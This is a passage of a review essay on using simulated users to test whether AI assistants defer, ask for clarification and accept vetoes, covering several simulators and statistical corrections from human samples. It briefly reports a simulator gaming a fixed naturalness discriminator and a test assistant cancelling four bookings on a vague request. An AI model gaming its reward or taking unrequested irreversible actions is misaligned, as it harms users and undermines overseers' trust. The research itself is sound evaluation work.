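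Ratings of realism have the same limitation. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, five internal experts rated the realism of six candidate simulators on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model was which. Such ratings are a sensible way to choose between simulators, but a reply can sound human and still be more accurate or patient than people's replies usually are.

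Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with a less helpful, "inattentive" user, who had a 20% chance at each clarification turn of giving a dismissive reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal user model did not account for this. When the first answer was final, REVOIR still had the highest correctness of the methods they compared, on the small and the large Llama model. When corrections were possible, it had the highest correctness on the large model. On the small one, its correctness was within 0.004 of that of a variant that maximises information instead of task reward, and it asked about half as many questions. The team then raised the chance of a dismissive reply in steps to 90% on the small model. REVOIR and that variant held up, while the ReAct assistants gave noticeably worse answers.

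This is good evidence that REVOIR doesn't need a perfectly attentive user. But a dismissive reply only withholds information, and an assistant can recognise it and move on. The test didn't try a higher rate of confident wrong answers from the user, which would shift REVOIR's weights toward the wrong intent.

### When the assistant and the user share a model

An assistant and a simulated user that run on the same model, or on models from the same family, may interpret each other's messages unusually well. The assistant may word its questions in ways the user model can easily interpret, and guess intents that the user model would also treat as likely. The advantage is greater for an assistant like REVOIR, which predicts the user's replies.

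In STaR-GATE, the trained Questioner's win rate varied with the model that played the user, though the reason is unclear. The rate fell from 72% to 65% when Andukuri and colleagues replaced the Mixtral Roleplayer with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it peaked at 62% with a Gemma model of similar size from Google. The Questioner had trained with Mixtral, so it may have adapted to that model's answers. But the Questioner itself started from the smaller Mistral model, which should have been the best partner if similarity were all that mattered. The replacements may have been worse at playing the user, as the team acknowledges.

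In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues kept the simulated user and the assistant fairly separate. The user always ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the assistant ran on Llama, Gemini, Claude or GPT-5.4-mini. REVOIR predicted the user's answers with different prompts from the simulated user's, but it predicted corrections with the same prompt. Among the methods that asked questions, REVOIR generally did best on Gemini and Claude with little or no reasoning, so its advantage probably does not depend on the assistant's model having the same developer as the user's.

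The separation doesn't extend to the breakfast tasks, where Llama 3.1 70B ran both the simulated user and every part of REVOIR, to match the earlier experiments. REVOIR predicted answers using a prompt almost word for word the same as the simulated user's. It still had to guess the user's preferences, but if it guessed right, it could predict the user's answers with a near copy of the user. Reflection-DPO makes no such predictions while running, so it couldn't benefit this way.

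This can't fully explain REVOIR's lead. Another version had the same near copy of the user but guessed whole sets of preferences instead of judging each one separately. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about as many as the untrained assistant, so the way REVOIR represents preferences clearly matters. Still, the match may account for some of REVOIR's 13 to 15 point lead over Reflection-DPO. Running the tasks again with a different model as the user would show how much.

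Using different models for the simulator, the judge and the assistant is harder than it sounds. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, requires all three to come from different model families. But in its main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both simulator and judge, and some of the 17 assistants were also Gemini models.

Another safeguard is to test the assistant with a second simulator that wasn't used in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) did this with a simulator fine-tuned on different data, and the same assistant performed better. Such a result makes it less likely that the assistant has merely learned one simulator's quirks, but it can't rule out quirks that both simulators share. If both answer more accurately than people do, tests with either one will overstate how useful it is for the assistant to ask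 questions.

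## The case for simulators trained on human conversations

Some researchers think the basic fault of today's simulated users is that they are assistants. Developers train assistant models to write complete, polite, well-organised messages and to help the other party reach a goal. People asking for help often leave things out, phrase them badly and lose interest halfway. These researchers think that prompting an assistant model to play a person works against its training, and that a simulator should learn from what people type. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, treats simulating users as a different problem from building assistants. It recommends starting from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant.

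### How UserLM-8B learns to be the user

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known simulator of this kind, UserLM-8B. The team trained it to predict the user's next message in a conversation, whereas an assistant model is trained to predict the assistant's. The training data came from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team removed near-duplicates (a single template accounted for 81,196 conversations), set some users aside for testing, and trained on the remaining 343,951 conversations.

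GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, without the details. From each one, the model then learned to:

- write the opening message, given only the summary;
- write each later message, given the summary and the conversation so far;
- produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

The team deliberately kept the summaries vague. Without a summary, researchers couldn't direct the model to a particular task, and when given a full description, the model mostly copied it. UserLM-8B therefore learned to make up the details itself, but a hidden goal in a deference experiment usually includes them.

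A comparison of starting models supports the view that assistant training is part of the problem. The team gave the same training to a base model and to an assistant version of Llama. A detector of AI-written text rated messages from the one that started as a base model 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 57% for the one that started as an assistant. However, the one that started as an assistant was slightly better at keeping to its goal.

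### How it compares with a prompted simulator

| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending when the real user did (F1, 100 is perfect) | 1.4 | 63.5 | not applicable |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | not measured |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | not measured |

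Naous and colleagues use the overlap figure to measure how well a simulator spreads information over several messages in its own words. The measure is ambiguous, since a user who never mentions half the goal will also have low overlap with it.

The role test is closer to clarification. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if it gives one, since somebody asking a question presumably doesn't know the answer. GPT-4o failed about 61% of the time. A simulated user like this could make an assistant's questions look far more useful than they would be with people.

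In the goal test, the assistant can't answer and suggests a different topic. Refusing the suggestion is a mild form of correction, and UserLM-8B refused much more reliably than GPT-4o. But the team had no figure for how often real people refuse, and assumed that more refusals are better. If people accepted such a suggestion a quarter of the time, GPT-4o would be the more realistic simulator.

GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at staying in role, keeping to the goal and ending conversations. The team concludes that better assistants can be worse simulated users, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general rule.

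Simulators trained on real conversations can still end them too early. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that people in WildChat wrote an average of 4.31 messages per conversation. A simulator with plain fine-tuning wrote 3.55, and most prompted ones wrote between 6.5 and 8.6. A prompted simulator with an instruction about length wrote 4.45, the closest to the human average, so an instruction in the prompt can sometimes match human conversation length as well as training does.

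### A harder user, or a more realistic one?

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users work with a GPT-4o assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. They interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But no people attempted the tasks, so the experiment shows only that UserLM-8B is harder for the assistant to work with than GPT-4o.

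Some of the difficulty came from rules the team added for this test. The team discarded UserLM-8B messages longer than 25 words, because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem. It also prevented the model from ending conversations and filtered out repeated messages. The researchers therefore partly or wholly controlled two of the model's main advantages, spreading out information and stopping at the right time.

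UserLM-8B also added requirements that were not part of its goal, such as a particular name for a function or a ban on certain commands. It did so at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for the GPT-4o user. Real people also add requirements as they go, but in an experiment, an invented requirement creates a mismatch between the simulated user's requests and the written goal. Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card* warns about invented requirements and recommends the model only for research.

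### Steering a model toward the user's role

If assistant training is the problem, it should leave traces inside the model. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in Qwen 3.5 9B. For each of 720 real conversations on varied topics, they had the model write one reflection from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's. Another model discarded reflections that didn't fit the assigned role.

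At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The team recorded h at the first word of each reflection, subtracted the assistant's version from the user's, and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h for the user's reflection − h for the assistant's reflection)

Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove the topic and leave mostly the difference in role. To steer the model, the team added this direction back while it was writing:

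new h = h + α × (length of h) × (v / length of v)

With α = 0.3, the push is 30% as long as h. The team applied it at a single layer, usually the eleventh, without retraining the model.

The direction pointed away from traits such as "accommodating", "cooperative" and "rational", although the relationships were modest. This is fairly convincing evidence that models represent the two roles differently, but it doesn't show that steering produces a realistic user.

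On 100 goals from MultiWOZ, a dataset of tasks such as booking travel, steering raised the average user-likeness score from 1.47 to 2.85. GPT-5 Mini scored the messages on a scale from 1 to 5 that combines brevity, informality and how gradually the message reveals information. In a separate check on WildChat, it gave real messages an average of 4.07, so the steered messages probably still fall well short of human ones. Thirty people also rated messages written for other goals, and steering raised the average rating from 2.23 to 3.77, which suggests that the improvement isn't just an artifact of GPT-5 Mini's scoring.

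The MultiWOZ test produced only opening messages, with no assistant to carry out the tasks, so it can't show a cost in task accuracy. Other tests by Jeong and colleagues found several costs of steering:

- In a separate set of requests, the share of each message that matched the wording of the goal rose from about 30% at α = 0.1 to 63% at α = 0.3. Some of the "user-like" messages were simply short copies of the goal.
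- In mathematics tutoring, 24.7% of the simulated student's messages contained a mistake at α = 0.3. The figure was 12.7% without steering and 9.7% for real students.
- The simulator followed descriptions of individual students less closely. With a writing-style profile in the prompt, its similarity to the real student fell from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5.
- When the model had to predict when real users would leave a conversation, strong steering made it predict departures more often, but no more accurately. About 15% of its predictions fell on the very first turn.

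The extra mistakes are the most worrying for deference experiments, because the value of asking the user depends on how often the user is wrong. These mistakes were about mathematics, not the student's own wishes, but steering still made the simulator less like people in how often it was wrong, which is the kind of quantity these experiments need to get right.

Prompting did better than steering in the tutoring test. Steering alone raised overall similarity from 2.61 to 2.73, while a prompt with the student's profile and typical message length reached 3.50. The prompt had an unfair advantage because the profile came from the same conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce. Still, an assistant model can evidently imitate a particular person much better when its prompt describes that person.

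### Profiles from real chats

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by putting evidence about real people into the prompt instead of retraining the model. GPT-4o read the WildChat conversations of 7,275 users and wrote a profile of each user with up to 15 instructions, most with quotations. One instruction, to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, is followed by messages in which the user did so.

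A GPT-4o judge compared simulated users with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour across 600 conversations. The profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile, so the gain came from the other four aspects (personality, writing style, information-sharing and pacing), where the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

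The quotations show the model how strongly to express each habit. Without them, it tends to exaggerate, which Zhu and colleagues call directive amplification. Many τ-bench tasks include a line about the customer's mood, like the one about Mei Davis being in debt and sad. When told "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset.

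Such lines can change the assistant's score. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the assistant throughout and removed the instructions about mood and manner from the simulated user's prompt. In the retail tasks, the assistant's average success rate across six simulator models rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. With GPT-4o as the user, the rate rose from 60.5% to 77.2%. The average for the airline tasks barely changed. Two experiments with the same assistant and tasks could therefore produce different success rates because one simulated customer exaggerated its assigned mood or manner.

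Adding the WildChat profiles then lowered average success by 3.2 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in retail. Rerunning the test with different profiles typically changed one simulator's results by six to eight points, so these differences are small, and the individual failures are more informative.

In two airline tasks, a more human way of writing led the simulated customer to the wrong outcome. In one, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking. Given a hesitant person's profile, it wrote "ahh yes please go ahead and cancel it" on the first attempt. In the other, a customer with a terse profile didn't say which two bookings to cancel, and the assistant cancelled four. These cases are closer to approving or vetoing an action than most simulator tests are.

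The prompt may have contributed to these failures. It gave the profile the "HIGHEST priority", but also explained that the profile controlled only how to express things, while the scenario controlled what to say. Giving the goal priority instead might have prevented some of the failures, though perhaps it would have made the writing less distinctive.

### Sounding natural and staying on task

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tackle this conflict directly. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, first learns from WildChat in much the same way as UserLM-8B. It then practises through reinforcement learning, in which it holds conversations and receives a reward for each:

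reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its goal, repeats itself word for word or takes the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. A conversation with any of these faults receives no reward. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulator conveys. The last term rewards the simulator for ending the conversation once it has conveyed everything and penalises it for ending earlier.

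The simulator earns its naturalness reward by fooling a discriminator, a small model trained to distinguish the simulator's messages from those of real users. When the discriminator was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to exploit it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The team therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. Using a language model to judge naturalness also worked badly, producing simulators that were easier to detect than one trained without any naturalness reward.

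The team tested each simulator on 2,000 goals, with four conversations per goal. It counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| User | Share of goal conveyed | Fooled at least one detector | Score from the strictest detector (0–100) | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 0.3 | 6.7% |
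| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 12.7 | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 25.3 | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 96.4 | 80.2% |

The strongest earlier simulator, from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), reached 14.1%. They also used simulators to train assistants, which they tested with 283 people. The model judges probably make a fair number of mistakes, because the figure for real users is below 100% even though the goals came from those users' own conversations.

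UserLM-2.0 is clearly the best of these simulators at both conveying its goal and passing as human, but the two aims still conflict. During reinforcement learning, it became better at conveying its goal and slightly more likely to fool at least one detector. It also developed patterns that the strictest detector, which specialises in one simulator at a time, could recognise, and its score on that detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4.

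UserLM-2.0 does much worse with complicated goals. When it had one part to convey, 91% of its conversations were valid, but when it had seven, only 13% were. Real users stayed above 80% in both cases. Goals in deference experiments often have several parts, because a simple request leaves little to ask about.

UserLM-2.0 seems to reduce one bias in tests of whether assistants ask for clarification. In the shorter conversations that Gul and colleagues analysed, real users conveyed about 56% of their goal in the opening message, while two prompted simulators conveyed 70% to 77%, which left the assistant less to ask about. UserLM-2.0's pattern of disclosure was closest to that of real users.

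### Why a forgotten goal ruins a deference test

The main objection to trained simulators is that a deference test needs a user with a stable goal, however human its messages sound. In the clarification example with two possible goals, asking looked worse than guessing when only 65% of the user's answers were accurate. A simulator that loses track of its goal could produce the same result, even with casual spelling and realistic hesitation. Zhou and colleagues also found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* that specialised simulators did poorly on τ-bench, whose tasks depend on exact details.

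Measures of style can miss this failure. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues secretly gave some simulated users a different but plausible goal. They applied measures from SimulatorArena, the benchmark that Jeong and colleagues used for their tutoring test. In matched pairs, the user with the correct goal scored higher on even the best measure only 52% of the time, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

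A researcher could run many conversations and keep only the valid ones. This would be cheap with UserLM-2.0, at about $0.11 per 100 valid conversations. But a user may convey more of the goal to an assistant that asks good questions. Discarding conversations in which the user conveyed too little could therefore remove many of the worst results for an assistant that never asks questions, making it look better than it is. Checking whether each answer agrees with the hidden goal would be safer than filtering by how much of the goal the user conveyed.

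Trained simulators are also hard to direct. An experiment on correction might need the user to object at a chosen moment, so that every assistant faces the same objection. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) tested whether simulators would make a specified kind of move in their next message. UserLM did so only 45% of the time, compared with 56% for a prompted base model.

### What chat logs leave out

Even a perfect imitation of WildChat users would have limited value for testing vetoes. WildChat users talked to a chatbot that couldn't access their files or act on their behalf. They could complain about an answer, but they had no reason to stop the assistant from deleting a folder or spending money, so a model trained on their conversations has few relevant examples to learn from. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator covers only chatbot conversations, and that simulating users of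 agents would mean learning how people check completed work and decide what to delegate.

Training on more of the same conversations can improve a simulator's feedback without filling this gap. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) adds to each WildChat message an inferred state describing how the user evaluates the assistant, and tests whether the resulting simulators criticise replies as users do. That could help simulate corrections in chat, but a user who complains about a bad paragraph might not notice a dangerous command.

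Better records are starting to appear. The study by Zhou and colleagues that altered users' goals uses 351 sessions in which real people worked with agents on apps, games and other projects, inspected the results and asked for changes. They tested six simulators on these sessions, and none was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching overall patterns of behaviour, and preserving individual users' goals and habits. Sessions like these could teach a simulator how people review finished work. To learn how people respond when an agent pauses for permission, a simulator would also need records of those pauses, including approvals that people give by pressing a button without typing.

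## The case for checking simulation against a human sample

Some researchers use simulated users but don't treat the results as findings about people. Zhou and colleagues take this position in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which compares 31 simulators with people on τ-bench. They consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. But success with a simulator only shows that the assistant works with that simulator, so a claim about real users needs a separate test with people.

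A team could use simulated users to try 20 rules for when an assistant should ask a question, then test the best two on people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with checking that a model matches people in one setting, then using it without people in another. They accept the second approach for exploration but not for confirming a result, because a match in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in another.

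Screening with a simulator also produces errors. In a replication of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A follow-up with people would identify these false positives, but it wouldn't test good ideas that the team had already dropped. For example, a team that screens with a simulated user that approves everything would never test a veto on people.

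### Two assistants, two different users

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users with the same persona can turn out to be different people when they talk to different assistants, so using one persona for both may not make the comparison perfect. A persona is usually a few lines long, and the model infers everything else about the person from the text in front of it, including the assistant's messages.

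In Lin and colleagues' example, the persona is a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The first coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may start to play a serious athlete. The second speaks more generally, so the model may play someone less active. If the second user is more satisfied, the researcher can't tell whether the coach was better or the user was easier to please. They call this change in the simulated user "user drift".

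The problem comes from what the models learned. Their training text mostly records what happened to people, not what happened in randomised trials. Athletes are more likely than other people to end up in technical conversations about training, so a technical conversation is evidence that the speaker is an athlete. In a real experiment, the participant was an athlete or wasn't before the coach said anything. Write x for a type of person and a for the assistant's behaviour. The average outcomes are then

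real experiment: Σ (average outcome for type x under a) × P(x)

simulated experiment: Σ (average outcome for type x under a) × P(x | a)

Randomisation makes P(x), the mix of people, the same in both conditions. In the simulation, this mix can change with a, so the measured effect combines the effect of the assistant with the effect of changing the users. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) had already described a version of this problem in simulated shopping, where changing a product's price in the prompt can also change details the prompt doesn't specify.

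Drift could easily arise in a comparison between an assistant that asks first and one that acts first, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this. A detailed question might lead the model to play a careful person with firm views, or someone whose request was muddled. Suppose half of real users are careful and half are hurried. Careful users get a good result 90% of the time when the assistant asks first and 60% when it acts first, while hurried users get one 50% of the time either way.

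| Share of careful users | Success, asks first | Success, acts first | Apparent gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in both conditions (no drift) | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| 80% with asking, 20% with acting | 82% | 52% | +30 points |
| 20% with asking, 80% with acting | 58% | 58% | 0 |

Drift can double the true effect or erase it, even though each type of user behaves realistically in every row.

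Deference experiments may suffer less from drift than this suggests, because the prompt usually states the hidden goal. Lin and colleagues started with personas that gave little more than age and sex, so the model had much more to invent. But prompts in deference experiments often omit how patient the user is, how much they know and how closely they check the assistant's work, and these traits largely determine whether asking or waiting for approval is worthwhile.

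### Negative controls

Lin and colleagues used negative controls, a tool from epidemiology, to detect drift. A negative control is something the treatment can't affect, so if it differs between conditions, that points to a fault in the comparison. A chat about a film, for example, shouldn't change a person's race or citizenship, or whether they had heard of the film before. After each conversation, the researchers asked the simulated user about such traits, putting each question to a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another.

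They measured the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer | first assistant) − P(answer | second assistant)|

The total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If 70% of simulated users call themselves Democrats after one assistant and 50% after the other, and the rest call themselves Republicans, the TVD is 0.2. Random variation alone usually makes the TVD slightly positive, so a small value isn't proof of drift.

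The team tested six models in three settings. In one, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In the other two, it asked an assistant for a book or a film, and the assistant had instructions to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably. For five of the models, each setting had 100 personas and 30 trials per persona. Gemini 3 Flash had 10 personas and five trials because of the computing cost.

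Answers to the negative controls differed substantially between conditions in most of these tests. The main exceptions were the two models that the team expected to be weakest at inferring context, which showed little drift in the film conversations. Lin and colleagues suggest that better models may drift more because they are better at inferring who would be in a given conversation. Two models are weak evidence for this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a newer simulator will solve the problem.

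Their proposed repair is to fill in the persona before the assistant can influence it:

1. Run both conditions and ask the simulated users for more details about themselves, such as income or favourite genre.
2. Pick one of the resulting answers at random, giving both conditions equal weight.
3. Add that answer to the persona in both conditions and start new conversations.
4. Repeat with two more details at a time until the negative controls stop differing much.

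The team first added details of region, income, education, marital status and religion, then 20 questions chosen for the topic. In the survey, drift fell over the rounds, although for several models it rose at first as the demographic details were added. The topic-specific questions then reduced it further. In the book and film conversations, many combinations of model and setting improved clearly, but GPT-OSS-20B barely changed. The measured effects also shifted in the early rounds before settling, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

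A settled effect can still be wrong, and the experiment can't show whether the repaired effects are closer to those in people because the team compared simulated users only with each other. Some of the controls are also debatable. The survey controls included the user's political ideology and views on gun violence, which real people might report differently after reading about border security.

A deference experiment would need its own controls, such as the simulated customer's age or past experience with the shop. Patience wouldn't be suitable, because a long series of questions can make a real person impatient. The hidden goal would also work if the researcher assigned it, because it shouldn't then depend on which assistant the participant got.

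### Right levels, wrong effects

A level is how often something happens, such as the success rate with an assistant that asks. An effect is how much that changes when the assistant behaves differently. Most checks of simulated users concern levels, or whether messages look human, while most conclusions about deference concern effects. The link between them is simple:

error in the effect = error in the level with asking − error in the level with acting

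Suppose real people succeed 66% of the time when the AI asks and 60% when it acts. A simulator that gives 63% in both conditions is only three points off each time, but it misses the six-point effect. Another that gives 84% and 78% is 18 points too high both times but gets the effect exactly right. Researchers have also measured a case where the simulated rate of user objections was correct but the effect on that rate was wrong.

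Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this gap with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants had read one of 11 messages about climate change, or none, and the researchers had recorded their beliefs, support for climate policies and effort on a task that funded tree planting. Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and message, then compared the models' predictions with the participants' actual responses.

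The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 23 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine points, roughly twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

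A prompt that makes simulated individual answers more accurate can make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji picked prompts using only participants who had read no message, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that produced the most accurate individual answers showed the model real answers from six similar people. It increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku on the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

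The errors were largest for tree planting, the only outcome that was an action. The models seemed to predict actions from attitudes too strongly. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in people but 0.39 in one model's predictions. This is worrying for studies of deference, where the important outcomes are also actions, such as correcting or stopping the assistant. Still, these were single survey responses from older, inexpensive models, and the errors may be different in conversations.

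Even a match on the effect itself may prove little. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. It counted a prediction as a match when a statistical test showed the predicted effect to be within 0.20 standard deviations of the human one. GPT-4 matched the human effect in 58 comparisons. Predicting no effect every time would have matched it in 72, including 42 of those 58.

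GPT-4 still did better than chance. It matched 16 effects that a prediction of zero missed, while a simulator that ignored the treatment would be expected to match fewer than two. These 16 are the informative cases, because if asking a question barely changes how real people fare, a simulated user that ignores the question will seem to pass the test.

The size of the human sample also limits how precise such a test can be, however many simulated users a researcher adds. According to Shao and colleagues, showing a match within 0.20 standard deviations requires more than about 136 people in each condition, and showing one within 0.10 requires about 540. For a success rate of 66%, those margins are about nine and five percentage points.

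### Correcting a simulation with a few people

Researchers can use a human sample to correct a simulator as well as to test it, because even a small sample lets them estimate the simulator's error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to experiments, treating human responses as the gold standard and a language model's responses as additional observations that may be useful.

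Suppose an assistant succeeds in 78% of 2,000 simulated episodes. The researcher then draws 100 more tasks from the same pool and runs each one twice, once with a simulated user and once with a person who has the same hidden goal. The assistant succeeds in 84 of these tasks with simulated users and 72 with people, which is 12 points lower. The corrected estimate is

78% − 12 points = 66%

The 100 people alone would have given an estimate of 72%. The correction lowers this because simulated users did better on these 100 tasks than on the other 2,000, which suggests that the 100 happened to be easier than the rest.

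That inference is only sound if the two kinds of user tend to succeed on the same tasks. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, makes this precise. Write h and s for the outcomes with human and simulated users. Then

standard error² = variance of (h − s) / 100 + variance of s / 2,000

If the true success rates are 66% and 78%, the variances are 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 for people and 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172 for simulated users. With a correlation of 0.6 between paired outcomes, the variance of the difference is about 0.161 and the standard error is about 0.041, compared with 0.047 for the 100 people alone. With no correlation, the standard error is about 0.064, so the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation.

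Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid that loss by giving the correction a weight, λ:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average on the paired tasks − simulated average on the other tasks)

Setting λ = 1 gives the full correction, and setting λ = 0 gives just the human average. The researcher estimates the best value of λ from the data, and *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that this value depends closely on the correlation between the paired outcomes.

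| Correlation | Best λ | People alone | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.047 |

In this example, the full correction improves on using people alone only if the correlation is above about 0.46. The weighted version is never worse than using people alone, apart from some error in estimating λ from a small sample. At a correlation of 0.6, it moves the estimate from 72% to about 68% and is as precise as a study with 152 people. Running millions more simulated episodes would raise that equivalent sample size only to about 156, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

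Real gains have been smaller. In a study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, which by the same arithmetic implies a correlation of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to estimate the simulator's error well still needs the simulator. A researcher who only wants to estimate a single success rate may often not need it.

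A deference experiment needs human participants in both conditions to correct the simulated results. If people try only the assistant that acts first, the researcher can correct that assistant's success rate but not the estimated effect of asking. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) allow a separate weight for each condition, which is useful when a simulated user is realistic until the assistant asks it a question. Having human participants in both conditions also deals with user drift, since they stay the same people whatever the assistant does.

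Estimating the difference between two conditions takes more people than estimating the level in one. With 100 people in each condition and a correlation of 0.6, the weighted correction would narrow the 95% margin of error on the difference from about 13 points to 11. A true gain of five points from asking would still be smaller than the margin of error. In a hypothetical example from van Loon and Kanopka, simulated predictions cost a cent each and correlate strongly with human answers, which cost $5 each. The best plan for a $5,000 budget still spends $4,850 on people. *Large Language Models (2024)*, an econometrics paper, similarly concludes that simulated subjects amplify human subjects but can't fully replace them.

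The comparison between simulated and real users also has to resemble the experiment. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, gave each simulated user the profile of a real participant. In one version, the simulated user ranked that participant's finished conversations, and in another it held conversations of its own. Only the second version would suit a deference experiment, because a finished conversation already contains the person's answers.

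The simulation error also depends on the mix of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues found that the hardest tasks looked harder with simulated users than with people in the United States, while moderate tasks looked easier. A 12-point correction estimated on one mix of tasks could therefore be wrong for another.

### People playing a part

Supporters of simulation can reply that the human standard is also flawed. These studies often have few participants, who are usually paid and acting out somebody else's goal. For example, the annotators who checked the simulated user for Nguyen-Hien and colleagues were playing the people who had asked the questions. A τ-bench participant who returns a water bottle doesn't own the bottle and won't lose money if the assistant refunds the wrong card.

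This could bias a deference experiment in either direction. Someone paid per task has a reason to approve everything and finish quickly. Someone who knows researchers are watching may read each message more carefully than a customer would. People also often ask questions because they haven't decided what they want, and an assigned goal removes that reason.

Hullman and colleagues point out that many behavioural studies are too small to give reliable results, yet few of the papers they reviewed consider errors in the human data when judging a simulator. A simulator could fail to match a small study because the study's result was wrong.

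Statistics can fix only some of this. If the participants are younger than the assistant's real users, a researcher can give older participants more weight. But if every participant was spending imaginary money, a researcher can't use weighting to learn how people behave with their own. The corrected 66% in the example is an estimate for people paid to pursue an assigned goal, and applying it to customers requires further argument.

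I think the reply weakens the human standard without putting simulated users on an equal footing.

Paid participants who are role-playing still misread questions, lose track of details and get bored in the ways people do. If success rates with simulated users and paid participants differ by 12 points, at least one of the two groups must be a poor guide to real customers, and researchers wouldn't know about the difference without the human sample.

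The standard is probably weakest for vetoes and shutdown, where a person's attention depends on what they stand to lose. Researchers could pay participants a bonus when the final result matches their goal, giving them a reason to check the assistant's plan before approving it. However, losing a bonus is still a mild penalty compared with losing one's own files.

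## Do simulated users answer questions as people do?

A clarification test depends on whether the user's answers are right, but also on how much each answer contains, how the user words it, and how much the user had already said before the assistant asked. In *AGENT-CQ* (2024), a system for generating and evaluating clarifying questions in search, simulated answers averaged about 13 words and human answers about 8. Yet people who judged 200 pairs of answers found the two kinds about equally relevant and useful, and slightly preferred the simulated ones for naturalness. Because judges can miss differences like the one in length, counting features of the conversations is safer than relying on ratings.

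### People and simulators on the same tasks

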